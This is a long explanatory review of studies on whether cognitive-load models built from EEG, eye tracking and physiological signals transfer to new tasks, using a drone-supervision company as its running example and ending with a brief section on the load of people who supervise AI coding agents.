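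Suppose the company trains a model on two jobs, watching a map and answering messages. People's eyes move more when the map gets busy and less when the messages get difficult. Only answering messages involves typing, so the model can tell the jobs apart, and it learns one rule for typing and the opposite rule for everything else. If each rule is right 80% of the time, the model will be 80% accurate for new people doing either job.

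The company then tries the model on route planning, which involves no typing. If people's eyes move less as planning gets harder, the model's rule is wrong for this task. If that relationship is as strong as the one in the original task, the model would be right only 20% of the time, and the earlier test would not have revealed this problem.

Fu, So and colleagues (2026) make this kind of inference in *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System*. They built an EEG device that looks like a pair of earphones on a neckband and records a single channel from the ear canals. People did four tasks at three levels of difficulty: checking sums, tapping keys in a pattern, comparing rotated shapes, and telling real words from invented ones. Recordings from 44 people were good enough to use. The researchers tested whether their models could distinguish the easiest level from the hardest in people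 the models had not been trained on.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 79% |
| Finger tapping | 71% |
| Mental rotation | 59% |
| Word recognition | 54% |
| Arithmetic and finger tapping together | 74% |

The last figure comes from a model that Fu and colleagues trained on both arithmetic and finger tapping and then tested on both, though they take it as a sign that accurate models can generalise to different tasks. The model's accuracy is close to 75%, the average of the two separate models, as one would expect if it had learned both tasks. They chose those two tasks because the separate models had done well on them, and left out the two on which the models had done little better than guessing.

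The result does show that one small model can handle two tasks for people it was not trained on, which is useful for a wearable device. To test transfer, Fu and colleagues could have trained a model on arithmetic and tested it on finger tapping, and then the reverse. Tapping would be a demanding test because people used one finger at the easiest level and several fingers of both hands at the hardest, so a model could have learned to detect movement rather than cognitive load.

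### Early failures with EEG

In a much-cited 2012 study, Carryl Baldwin and Brandon Penaranda tested whether neural networks trained on EEG from one working memory task would work on another. Ke, Qi and colleagues (2014) report in *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task can work* that accuracy averaged 87.1% when the training and test data came from the same task. When they came from different tasks, it averaged 44.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The networks therefore failed to transfer even between similar tasks.

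Carina Walter and colleagues tried a more practical version in 2013. They trained a model on three simple tasks, in which people held back responses, did a verbal n-back, or remembered items while reading. They then tested it on people learning from diagrams and solving algebra problems. According to Ke and colleagues, the model's accuracy was not significantly above chance.

Ke and colleagues reported a more encouraging result when they tested whether a model trained on n-back memory tasks could estimate load in the more complex Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Seventeen students did verbal and spatial n-back tasks at four levels, from 0-back to 3-back. After a short rest, they did the battery at low, medium and high difficulty, with one block of five and a half minutes at each level.

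Thirty electrodes and seven frequency bands gave 210 features for every two seconds of EEG. Ke and colleagues trained a separate model for each student. They expected the absolute level of load to differ between the tasks, so they had the models estimate load on a continuous scale rather than classify it. They judged each model by the correlation between its estimates and the difficulty level.

With all 210 features, the average correlation was not significantly different from zero. Ke and colleagues then removed features step by step, keeping those that helped a model trained on n-back predict difficulty in the multi-task simulation. They chose the features on two thirds of the data and checked the result on the remaining third, rotating the thirds so that each was used once for checking. The best sets averaged 33 features. The correlation was 0.74 on the data used to choose the features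 and 0.60 on the held-out data.

This shows that some EEG features changed with difficulty in both kinds of task. But Ke and colleagues used labelled data from the multi-task simulation to choose the features, and they acknowledge that they did not test the chosen features on a task they had not used for the selection. To choose features for pavement robots in the same way, the drone company would first have to record people supervising the robots at known levels of difficulty.

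The held-back data were also not very new, because they came from the same student, day and three blocks as the data used for choosing. With only one block per difficulty level, any feature that happened to rise or fall with difficulty across the blocks could have helped, whether or not it reflected load. Some of the useful features were fast rhythms at the sides of the head, where the researchers suspect muscle activity had an influence.

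The estimates also put the levels in roughly the right order, but their values were inaccurate. The simulation's levels were labelled 1, 2 and 3, and the mean squared error was above 1.4, so the typical error was more than one level. Always answering "2" would have given a mean squared error of about 0.67. Ke and colleagues did not expect the values to match, because 3-back is not necessarily as demanding as the simulation's hardest level. But software that steps in when load exceeds a fixed threshold needs approximately correct values.

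### A test with the task left out

Boring, Ridgeway and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography reveals task-general and task-specific correlates*, did leave a whole task out. They analysed EEG from 33 people who did three tasks in one session:

- *n-back:* 0-back or 2-back with letters.
- *Mental arithmetic:* adding three numbers of one digit or three digits.
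- *Object tracking:* following two or six of 14 identical moving dots.

The researchers chose tasks that differed in what people saw, how long each trial lasted and how people responded. People pressed a key for every letter in the n-back task, pressed one key at the end of a trial in the arithmetic task, and clicked on the dots with a mouse in the tracking task. People often respond more slowly in a harder n-back task, so a model could learn the timing of the brain activity that accompanies a key press, which would be useless in a task with no regular key presses.

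Each task had five easy and five hard blocks in a mixed order. On average, the easy and hard blocks came at almost the same point in the task, so slow changes such as tiredness could not easily be mistaken for changes in load.

Models trained on two of the tasks distinguished high from low load in the third reliably better than chance. Their output also correlated with people's ratings of mental effort. Models that used only alpha or only beta rhythms also transferred, but those that used only theta or only the slower delta rhythm did considerably worse than the full models. This counts against the common view that theta is one of the clearest signs of load. Hamann and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the cockpit, so there is evidently no agreed list of EEG features that work in every task.

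All three of Boring and colleagues' tasks were short computer exercises in a laboratory, which people did on the same day with the same electrodes. The result is good evidence that some transfer is possible under those conditions, but drone supervision differs from all three tasks much more than the tasks differ from each other.

Later studies report higher figures. A table in *The Neuro-Cardiac Symbiotic Engine* lists cross-task accuracies of 81.3% for a 2023 method and 96.61% for a 2024 method applied to n-back and the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The 2024 method is a form of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model with data from the new task, so its accuracy does not show how a model would perform before such data is available.

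### REVELIO: four tasks and 83 people

*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between tasks that differ much more, combining two studies. In the driving study, 51 people used a driving simulator and did n-back tasks. In the gaming study, 37 people did the n-back task and played two commercial video games. In *Overcooked! 2*, they prepared restaurant orders, and at the hardest level they controlled two cooks. In *Hogwarts Legacy*, they flew a broom through a series of rings. Five people took part in both studies, so there were 83 participants.

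Sensors recorded heartbeats, skin conductance, muscle activity, breathing, skin temperature and eye movements, and a camera recorded faces. Neural networks classified 40-second windows of this data as low or high load. In the main tests of transfer, the networks used data from the body sensors and the eye tracker but not the face recordings. Oppelt and colleagues always tested the networks on people who were not in the training data.

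The table shows the AUROC of one type of network. Each row is a model, and each column is a task on which the researchers tested it.

| Trained on | n-back | Driving | *Hogwarts Legacy* | *Overcooked! 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Driving | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
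| All tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The model trained on all tasks (bottom row) did almost as well on each task as a model trained on that task alone. This doesn't show that it is a general model of cognitive load, because none of the models trained on a single other task was much better than chance at driving, and the n-back model was clearly worse than chance.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. When tested only on the n-back data from the driving study, the driving model scored 0.78, as high as a model trained on those data. That n-back model scored only 0.59 on driving. A developer who wants to use a laboratory task to build a model for a real job therefore has to test transfer from the laboratory task to the job.

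Oppelt and colleagues then left each task out in turn and trained a slightly larger network on all the others. They compared it with a network trained only on the left-out task.

| Task | Trained on this task | Trained on the other tasks | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.77 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.41 | −0.47 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.79 | −0.09 |

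For three of the tasks, the loss was modest, and the model could still usefully rank windows by load. For driving, its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so reversing its rankings would have improved them.

The calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.45 on driving, and from at most 0.07 to between 0.08 and 0.20 on the other three tasks. The driving model was therefore often confident and wrong, which is particularly dangerous if software acts only when the model is confident.

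Training on more tasks did not reliably help a model on a new task. With equal amounts of training data, models trained on several tasks did much better than models trained only on driving, because training on driving prepared models poorly for the other tasks. But when driving was the new task, models trained on several tasks usually did worse than models trained on one. Other differences were mostly small, and adding more data from the same tasks had no consistent effect.

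The average AUROC on a left-out task was 0.66, but that figure describes none of the four tasks well. It is also a poor guide to performance on a fifth task, because the researchers tested transfer on only four, however many windows of data they used. One serious failure in four shows that transfer can fail badly, but four tasks are too few to estimate how often it will.

The failure is particularly relevant to supervisors because driving was probably the closest of the four tasks to supervisory control. The driving data came from an earlier database on autonomous driving, in which one measure of performance was how quickly people reacted to critical events.

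### Was it the task, or the people and the set-up?

The driving and gaming studies involved mostly different people, took place at different times and had different set-ups. A model trained on a game and tested on driving is therefore tested on a new group as well as a new task. Oppelt and colleagues could partly separate these changes because both studies included the n-back task. If a model trained on one study does worse on the other study's n-back task, a change of task cannot be the reason.

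They trained models on all the data from one study and tested them on the other. The table compares these models with models trained on other people from the same study as the test data.

| Test data | Trained on the same study | Trained on the other study | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back, driving study | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Driving | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| n-back, gaming study | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
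| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

With the task unchanged, switching to a new group and set-up produced a loss of 0.10 in one direction and 0.22 in the other. If this part of the loss is about the same for every task in a study, it can be subtracted from the total. For driving, 0.46 − 0.10 leaves 0.36, so the change of group and set-up accounts for only about a fifth of the loss. For *Overcooked! 2*, 0.26 − 0.22 leaves 0.04, and for *Hogwarts Legacy*, 0.30 − 0.22 leaves 0.08. With a smaller network, the remainders for the games were somewhat larger, up to 0.12, but the change of group and set-up still accounted for more than half of the loss.

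The subtraction is only an approximation. People move their heads and eyes more in a game than in an n-back task, so a change in the position of a camera or eye tracker might matter more in the game. A similar effect could explain some of the loss that seems to come from driving itself. But the earlier test also suggests that the change of task matters. When Oppelt and colleagues left out only the driving task, the AUROC was only 0.41, even though the training data included n-back recordings from the driving study.

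The games also show that a new task is not always harder than a new group. Leaving out *Hogwarts Legacy* alone reduced performance by only 0.09, because the training data still included other tasks from the gaming study. Leaving out the whole gaming study reduced it by 0.30. If the drone company tests its model on pavement robots with its own staff and sensors, it may get a good result that another company could not repeat.

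Oppelt and colleagues also found direct evidence that the models had picked up differences between the studies. They used the features that the trained networks calculated during the n-back task to predict which study a person came from. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81, although the task was the same and the networks had not been trained on these people. They could not tell whether the differences came from the people, the period or the set-up. Sex is an unlikely explanation, because training on men and testing on women, or the reverse, made no significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons.

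### What "low load" meant in driving

The low-load examples also complicate the driving result. For driving, they came only from resting baselines, while for the n-back task and *Overcooked! 2* they included people doing an easy version of the task. A model trained on the driving data therefore learned to distinguish driving from resting, not demanding driving from easy driving.

This makes both of the main driving figures hard to interpret. The AUROC of 0.88 for a model trained on driving may partly reflect how easily sensors can detect that someone is looking at a road and responding to events. The 0.41 for a model trained on the other tasks does not show how well it would distinguish a quiet motorway from a busy junction, because the researchers did not test this.

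The label is probably only part of the explanation. The low-load examples for *Hogwarts Legacy* also came only from baselines, yet leaving out that game lowered performance by just 0.09. However, those baselines resembled the game much more than rest resembles driving. In one, people watched a recorded broom race while pressing buttons at random, and in the other they practised flying. Oppelt and colleagues chose these activities to keep movement and visual stimulation similar.

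### The best signal changed with the task

Oppelt and colleagues also trained networks on one type of signal at a time. The table shows the AUROC for five of these networks, each trained and tested on the same task but on different people.

| Signal | n-back | Driving | *Hogwarts Legacy* | *Overcooked! 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Eye movements | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
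| Facial expressions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Electrical activity of the heart | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Skin conductance | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Pupil size was the best of these signals for the n-back task and both games, but one of the worst for driving. Facial expressions were the best for driving, but no better than guessing for the games. A developer who chose sensors based on the n-back task would probably buy an eye tracker that measures pupils, and would then learn relatively little from it about drivers' cognitive load.

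Oppelt and colleagues suggest that changing light and constant scanning of the scene made pupil size less reliable in the simulator. Eye movements may have been informative because people look around when they drive, whether or not the drive is mentally demanding. This would help a model distinguish driving from rest even if eye movements did not reflect cognitive load.

The result for facial expressions needs even more caution. The n-back AUROC of 0.76 combines data from both studies, but it was 0.85 in the driving study and 0.54 in the gaming study. People are unlikely to show mental effort on their faces in one laboratory session but not in another. Oppelt and colleagues think camera framing and lighting contributed more to the predictions than cognitive load did.

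Combining signals made the models less dependent on one sensor. Models that used both the body sensors and the eye tracker were never significantly worse than models that used the best single signal. But the 0.41 on driving also came from this combination, so combining signals did not solve the transfer problem.

### Did the estimates follow people's experience?

A model may also have to handle a new difficulty level of a familiar task. Oppelt and colleagues trained networks on only the easiest and hardest versions of a task, then tested them on the version in between. For the n-back task, the networks' average estimated probability of high load was 0.39 for 1-back, 0.58 for the unfamiliar 2-back and 0.65 for 3-back. The networks also ordered the levels of *Hogwarts Legacy* correctly. For *Overcooked! 2*, they could not distinguish the medium level from the easy one, but people's ratings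 of those two levels did not differ significantly either.

The networks had therefore learned something more graded than "low" and "high". Oppelt and colleagues tested whether it was cognitive load or only task difficulty by comparing the estimates with people's raw TLX scores on the n-back task. Within each person, the estimates rose and fell with the ratings, but this relationship was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for difficulty level.

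Suppose Ana finds 2-back almost as demanding as 3-back, while Ben finds it almost as easy as 1-back. A model that estimates cognitive load should score Ana's 2-back close to her 3-back and Ben's close to his 1-back. Oppelt and colleagues found no evidence that their models did this. Each person rated only three to six levels, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship between the ratings and the models' estimates. But the models were trained on labels that would be the same for Ana and Ben, so their training did not reward them for picking up such differences.

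Across all the n-back data, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.24 with people's ratings, while the label of the task version, low or high, had a correlation of 0.69. Part of the gap arises because the model's typical output differs from person to person, which weakens a correlation across people. Still, the version of the task a person was doing was a far better predictor of their rating than the model's estimate from measurements of their body and eyes.

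## Finding out why a model fails to transfer and what can be done

Suppose the drone company's model has an AUROC of 0.80 with drones and 0.50 with pavement robots. The second score shows that the model failed to transfer but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. Recording more drone shifts will not help if supervising robots uses different mental abilities, and new sensors will not help if the operators had given up during the hardest periods.

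### Different tasks use different abilities

In a memory task, load comes mostly from holding and updating items, while in drone supervision it may come mostly from searching a map. These demands can affect the same signal in opposite ways. For example, people's fixations tend to lengthen when they have more to think about and shorten when they have more to look at, as Gorin and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle video game. A model that learned from the memory task that long fixations mean high load could therefore predict low load when a map search is demanding.

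Most of the successful transfers in the review by Pušica and colleagues were between similar tasks. One model was 89% accurate across an n-back task and an addition task, but the addition task relied heavily on memory, and people found the matching levels of the two tasks about equally demanding. Another reached 81.3% across four n-back tasks that differed only in what people had to remember. When researchers trained a model on a hybrid n-back task and tried it on a flight simulation, its estimates did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight.

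A model may fail to transfer between tasks because the tasks use different abilities, or because it learned something superficial about the first task. *Cognitive state monitoring and the design of adaptive instruction in digital environments* (Gerjets, Walter and colleagues, 2014) suggests both explanations for Baldwin and Penaranda's failure to transfer EEG models between three memory tasks. In one task, people read sentences and then typed letters they had memorised. They typed about twice as often in the easy version because the lists were shorter. In the n-back task, people made errors on about 10% of the easy trials and 30% of the hard ones, so they saw more error messages in the hard version. A model could have learned that typing means low load in the first task and that error messages mean high load in the second, and neither rule would work elsewhere. The tasks may also use different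 abilities, because the third required people only to hold a list in memory, without updating it or switching between activities.

To check for this cause, the company can record a few people supervising robots at known difficulty levels and see whether each feature changes in the same direction as it did with drones. If some features reverse, it can repeat the comparison with matched amounts of typing, movement and feedback. If a reversal then disappears, differences in those amounts probably caused it.

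### People learn and change strategy

A task becomes less demanding with practice, but the experimenter's label for it stays the same. Gerjets and colleagues give the example of adding two-digit numbers in base 8, where 23 + 77 = 122. These sums take a lot of thought at first, but with enough practice they become about as easy as ordinary addition. In their experiment, people's ratings of load fell over time within each difficulty level.

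Giving a whole session a single load label can make a good model look bad. For example, experienced drone operators supervising eight robots for the first time might find it hard at first and fairly easy after an hour, but the company labels the whole session "high load". A model that correctly detects the fall in load is then scored as wrong for the second half.

Experience can reverse which of two designs imposes less load. Gerjets and colleagues describe research in which labels placed inside a diagram reduced load for novices, who would otherwise have had to search for the explanations. The same labels increased load for more advanced learners, who no longer needed them but could not avoid reading them. A model trained on data from new recruits could therefore rank two robot displays in the wrong order for experienced staff.

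People may also find another way to do the task. Gorin and colleagues describe a study in which Di Stasi and colleagues had people play a simulated firefighting game using two different strategies. Players who had to predict how the fires would develop looked at each spot for longer than players who compared the sizes of the fires. A gaze-based model would probably have given different load estimates for the two groups, even if their load was the same.

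A simple check is to repeat one fixed difficulty level at the start, middle and end of the session. If the operators' ratings and the model's estimates both fall, the model is probably tracking changes in the operators, and the label is out of date. If only the ratings fall, the model is probably responding to the task. Asking operators how they chose which robot to help, and comparing their answers with the order in which they selected the robots, can reveal a change of strategy.

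### People give up when the demand is too high

Pupils usually widen as a task gets harder, but only up to a point. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen review experiments in which people tried to remember strings of digits they heard. Adults' pupils stopped widening at 9 digits in a study by Granholm and colleagues and at 13 in one by Peavler, and then narrowed. Children's pupils stopped widening at about 6 digits. In an experiment by Poock, overloaded people's pupils were smaller on average than before the task began.

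The n-back task can produce the same pattern. In *Cognitive load influences oculomotor behavior in natural scenes*, pupil size rose slightly with *n* and dropped sharply at 9-back or 10-back, with large differences between people. Pupils also tended to be smaller when people failed at their hardest level than when they succeeded, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect on transfer depends on which part of the curve each task covers. Suppose an operator's pupils measure 3.6 mm with two drones, 4.0 mm with four and 4.3 mm with six. The model learns that wider pupils mean more load. When she supervises robots instead, her pupils measure 4.1 mm with four, 4.4 mm with eight and 3.9 mm with twelve, by which point she has stopped trying to keep up. The model gives its lowest estimate for twelve robots, when the company most needs a warning.

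That estimate may be correct if load means the capacity a person is using on a task, since someone who has given up is using little. But the company would be wrong to conclude that she could take on more robots. EEG can be ambiguous in the same way. When Gerjets and colleagues explored the conditions they had left out of their main analysis, the recordings from very easy and very hard tasks looked similar.

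The point at which people give up also varies. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen note that it probably depends on whether the instructions tell people to keep rehearsing the digits. Longo and colleagues describe a theory of motivation in which people also stop trying sooner when success matters less to them. An operator may therefore give up on controlling twelve simulated robots but keep trying with twelve real ones.

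Testing several difficulty levels shows whether the signal rises and then falls. If it falls at the level where errors become common, the operators have probably disengaged. The company can then repeat that level with a bonus for good performance. If the signal recovers, motivation was at least part of the problem.

### People differ in capacity and bodily response

A new task often comes with new people, who may differ in how much load a task causes them and in how their bodies respond to that load. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe a study by Ahern and Beatty in which more intelligent people had smaller pupil responses during arithmetic and made fewer errors, apparently because they needed less effort. In a study of analogies by van der Meer and colleagues, people who were better at reasoning had larger pupil responses, perhaps because they tried harder on an unfamiliar problem.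 Responses can also differ with age. During the search in a memory-search task, younger people's pupils widened more when the task was harder, but older people's did not.

*Cross-Subject Statistical Shift Estimation for Generalized Electroencephalography-based Mental Workload Assessment* (2019) distinguishes two ways in which people's data can differ. In a *marginal shift*, the readings have a different distribution, for example because one operator has a naturally fast pulse. In a *conditional shift*, the same readings correspond to different levels of load in different people. Pušica and colleagues note that theta does not increase with load in everyone. Subtracting each person's average can correct for a fast pulse, but not for theta that does not respond to load.

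*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (Sale, Stolar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose on new people. Seventy-two people did four tasks at once in a simplified flight simulator, at three levels of load, while a webcam recorded their faces. Models based on facial movements were 85% accurate overall but only 43% accurate for new people, where guessing would give 33%. Part of the gap may be due to data leakage, because neighbouring 60-second windows overlapped by half.

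To find out whether the people or the task caused the model to fail, the company can test it on the original and new operators, with each group working with both drones and robots. If the model works for new operators with drones but fails for the original operators with robots, the problem is probably the task. If the reverse happens, the problem is probably the people.

### Automation changes the work from acting to watching

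Longo and colleagues point out that technology has changed both how much mental processing people do and whether it is active or passive. If drone operators fly around storms by hand but the pavement robots reroute themselves, the robot supervisor may think as hard as the drone operators while hardly moving. A model that relies on signs of action will then underestimate her load.

The evidence for this cause is indirect but comes from several kinds of signal. In Sale and colleagues' simulator, people's mouths moved more under high load, probably because they were answering more radio calls, and their heads dropped as they looked down at the keyboard. Both signs would largely disappear if software answered the calls. Movement may also widen the pupils. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe tasks in which people press a button for some cues and hold back for others. Pupils widen less when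 people hold back than when they press the button, even though holding back requires control.

Gerjets and colleagues also criticise a study by Heger and colleagues, who trained an EEG model to distinguish rest from tasks that involved pressing keys. Heger and colleagues then applied the model to reading, as low load, and typing, as high load, and described the transfer as successful. However, the model may have detected only movement. If so, it would class a supervisor as resting while they silently worked out why three robots had stopped.

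The company could test for this by recording an operator handling a busy period, and later having her watch a replay of a similar period in which software takes the same actions. Both times, she would rate her load and answer occasional questions about what the robots are doing. If her ratings and answers are similar but the model's estimate drops sharply during the replay, the model depends on the operator taking action.

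### What each remedy needs from the new task

Some remedies require no recordings of people doing the new task, and others require recordings with a label for the load in each period.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new task | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on short memory tasks | No training data, but probably ratings and error rates to match difficulty levels | Memory tasks and the job affect the signals in the same way |
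| A few minutes of data from each user | Usually labelled recordings | The user's responses stay the same after calibration |
| Training on several tasks | Nothing | The new task resembles at least some of the old ones |
| Domain adaptation | Recordings, which in some versions need labels | Load has the same effect on the signals once the data are aligned |
| Predictors tied to the operator's goals | System logs and an analysis of the job | Designers know what the operator is trying to achieve |

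If the company has labelled recordings from the new task, robot supervision, it can avoid the transfer problem by training a new model on them and ignoring the drone data. That may be the sensible choice, but it doesn't solve the problem, so the company will have to collect labels again for its next job.

Researchers who adapt an old model to a new task should also check whether the old model still contributes anything. Suppose the drone model, adjusted with ten labelled minutes from each of 20 robot supervisors, has an AUROC of 0.75 for new supervisors. If a model trained from scratch on the same minutes scores 0.74, the drone data have added almost nothing.

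### Calibrating on short memory tasks

Gerjets and colleagues propose training models on short laboratory tasks in which only the load on memory and attention changes, and then applying them to the real task. They argue against training on realistic tasks because harder versions nearly always look different or require different movements.

One study combined two tasks so that the model could not rely on the peculiarities of either: an n-back task with digits, and a task in which people judged whether sentences were true while memorising letters. Performance on both tasks predicts how well people learn, but people who are good at one are not necessarily good at the other, which suggests that the tasks use different mixtures of abilities. Within each task, the display and the key presses were the same at every difficulty level. People received no feedback, so errors did not produce extra messages.

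The real task was algebra. Every problem contained four numbers and about the same amount of text, and the difficulty depended on how many of the numbers people had to combine. The subtraction problems ranged from the easiest, where the answer was one of the numbers, to the hardest, where people had to calculate (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*).

The researchers left out the EEG from 125 milliseconds before each key press to 125 milliseconds after it. They also compared each demanding interval with a nearby quiet one to remove slow drifts in the signal. Models trained only on the two memory tasks distinguished easy from hard algebra with 73% average accuracy in 16 people. There were two tests for each person, and the result was significant in 22 of the 32.

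The researchers used ratings and errors from the algebra problems to choose two of the three difficulty levels for each task, dropping levels that were much easier or harder than the rest. They also used people's own ratings to define low and high load. The model never trained on algebra, but the test left out the conditions in which the model was most likely to fail. A company that wanted to match levels in the same way would need ratings and error rates from robot supervision.

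The method would also be hard to apply to supervisors. An algebra problem has a clear beginning and end, and the person then briefly has nothing to work out. A supervisor may think about one robot while watching five others, so the company would have no obvious quiet interval to use for comparison.

### A few minutes from each new user

Calibration can greatly improve accuracy for a new person. When Sale and colleagues built a separate model for each participant, two minutes of data at each of the three load levels gave 50% accuracy. With more data, accuracy reached 73% and was still rising. A new operator could easily provide six minutes of recording, but 50% is only modestly better than the 43% that the general model achieved without any data from that person.

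All of these data were labelled and came from the same simulator. The result shows that calibration can help with new people, but not that a model calibrated on one task will work for the same person on another. If the drone company calibrates the model with drones, it still has to test it with robots.

Users can also provide labels. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an AI assistant that offers help when it detects overload. Users first answer questions about their load, and the software uses their answers to adjust a model based on skin conductance and mouse movements. It then keeps changing the threshold for offering help according to whether the user accepts the help and answers correctly. When a user declines help and makes a mistake, the threshold rises, so the software offers help less readily. This could be the wrong adjustment if the user declined because she was too busy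 to read the offer.

The benefits of calibration may also fade. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a model that identifies which task a person is doing, not how much load they are under. A few labelled examples improved its predictions, especially examples from the person being tested. But the model may have learned that person's usual brain activity or the conditions of that recording, and the paper warns against assuming similar results in another session or on another day. The drone company should therefore calibrate on one day and test on another.

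### Training on several tasks

Training a model on many tasks should give it less opportunity to rely on the peculiarities of any one. This approach is attractive because it needs no data from the new task, but the results so far are disappointing. In the test by Oppelt and colleagues, for example, a model trained on the other tasks did worse than chance on driving.

In that study, training on several tasks significantly outperformed training on the best single task in only one of eight comparisons. That is a demanding standard, because a developer does not know in advance which single task will be best. Training on several tasks gives some protection against choosing a bad one.

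Some training methods aim to improve transfer by encouraging a model to use patterns that all the training tasks share. Oppelt and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which they improved only marginally on ordinary training with all the data pooled. Most research on these methods concerns recognising people's actions, so the results for cognitive load could differ.

The choice of tasks probably matters more than their number. Four computer games played with the same controller may teach a model less about supervision than two tasks that differ in how people move, what they see and whether they act or watch. Each task should also include easy and hard periods that look alike, or the model can learn a separate shortcut for each task.

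### Domain adaptation

A common form of domain adaptation transforms the old and new data so that their distributions match. In many versions, the new data need no labels.

Suppose a drone operator's heart rate averages 72 beats per minute in easy periods and 78 in hard ones, so the model classes anything above 75 as high load. Robot supervisors work standing up and average 84 and 90, so the model would class all their periods as high load. If easy and hard periods are equally common, the overall averages are 75 for drone operators and 87 for robot supervisors. Subtracting each job's overall average puts easy periods at −3 and hard ones at +3 in both jobs, so a threshold of zero works for both.

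Now suppose that heart rate falls when robot supervision gets harder, from 90 to 84, because people stop moving to concentrate. The average is still 87, and the set of readings looks the same as before. Subtracting the average now gives the wrong answer for every period. No method that uses only unlabelled heart rates can tell these two situations apart. The company needs at least a few labels, or another reason to believe that load affects heart rate in the same direction in both jobs.

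Alignment can also fail if one set of recordings contains more hard work than the other. If the company records robot supervisors only on a quiet day, about half of their readings will be above that day's average, and the model will predict high load about half the time.

These problems make the very high accuracies reported for some adapted models hard to interpret. Two laboratory tasks with equal numbers of easy and hard trials suit the method unusually well. Developers can also inflate the results by using labels from the new task to choose the model's settings, even if they call the adaptation unlabelled. Oppelt and colleagues left domain adaptation for future work, so their study does not show whether it would have improved the driving results.

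### Predictors tied to goals

A click or an eye movement can mean different things in different jobs, but the time left before something goes wrong may have a more consistent meaning. In Boehm and colleagues' refuelling game, one of the best predictors of slow responses was the drones' average fuel level, weighted towards drones that were nearly empty. This average reflected how close people were to failing at their main goal.

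The drone company could look for a predictor that applies to both of its jobs, such as the share of the available time that a task takes up. If a drone has 90 seconds of spare battery and the operator needs 60 seconds to replan its route, the task takes up 67% of the available time. If a robot has to leave a crossing within 30 seconds and needs 20 seconds of help, the figure is also 67%. The time pressure is the same even though the screens, controls and movements differ.

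This approach assumes that operators notice the problem and care about it. A supervisor who has not seen the stranded robot feels no pressure from it, however little time is left. The predictor also describes the task load, so it cannot distinguish a novice from an expert without more information about them. It is reasonable to guess that Boehm and colleagues' fuel measure would be useful in another job, but they tested it only in the game they designed it for.

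*GazeMind* (2026) tests a related idea, telling the model what the person is doing. Its system uses a language model to estimate low, medium or high load from eye movements, given a description of how gaze relates to load in the current task, such as reading or playing a game. The system was 62.7% accurate, while conventional models trained on labelled gaze data reached only 33% to 38% across users and tasks, little or no better than guessing.

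The task descriptions seem to have helped, but they may not account for the whole gain, because the system also adapts to individual users. The drone company would also have to know how gaze changes with load in robot supervision before it could write such a description for the language model. If it learned this from labelled recordings of robot supervisors, it would still be using labels from the new task.

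### What to do when a model has just failed

The company can work through the possible causes in an order that starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **Check the test.** See whether the sensors worked and whether ratings or response times changed with the difficulty of robot supervision. If they did not, the failure is weak evidence against the model.
2. **Look at how the model failed.** If it still ranks periods correctly but all its outputs are too high, a new baseline or threshold may be enough. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that its features no longer carry useful information, or that they help for some people and mislead for others. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that an important relationship has reversed.
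3. **Repeat the old task.** Have the robot supervisors do some drone supervision with the same sensors. If the model fails there too, the cause is probably the people or the equipment, and calibration for each user is worth trying.
4. **Plot the criterion measure and the estimates by difficulty and by time.** A rise followed by a fall at the hardest level suggests that people gave up. A steady decline at a constant level suggests learning. In either case, correct the labels before changing the model.
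5. **Compare acting with watching.** If the estimates drop whenever the software takes over but the ratings do not, remove the features that depend on movement and train the model on periods of watching as well.
6. **Train a small model on labelled robot data and test it on other robot supervisors.** If it works, the sensors can detect load in this job and the old model had learned the wrong rule. If it also fails, the company may need different sensors, better labels or simply more people.
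7. **Test the repaired model on fresh data.** Use people and days that played no part in the earlier steps. To claim that the model now transfers, the company also has to try it on a third job without using any labels from that job.

The sixth step needs labelled data only for diagnosis, so a few supervisors may be enough to show whether a feature has reversed. If that small model already works well enough for the company's purpose, collecting more robot data may be cheaper than continuing to repair the drone model.

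## Measuring the load of people who supervise AI assistants and agents

Many people now supervise AI assistants, which respond to requests, and AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the load of this work, mostly with instruments developed for drivers and pilots.

### How the job differs from watching drones

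Suppose the drone company employs a software engineer who supervises several coding agents. The agents write and test changes to the route-planning program and ask for her approval before certain actions. Her job differs from the drone operator's in ways that matter for measurement:

| What older models assume | Drone operator | Supervisor of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Software can tell when a person is needed | A drone that leaves its route triggers an alert | A faulty change can pass every test and trigger nothing |
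| Events come at a known rate | An experimenter can set the number of gusts | Requests depend on the agents' plans and the engineer's instructions |
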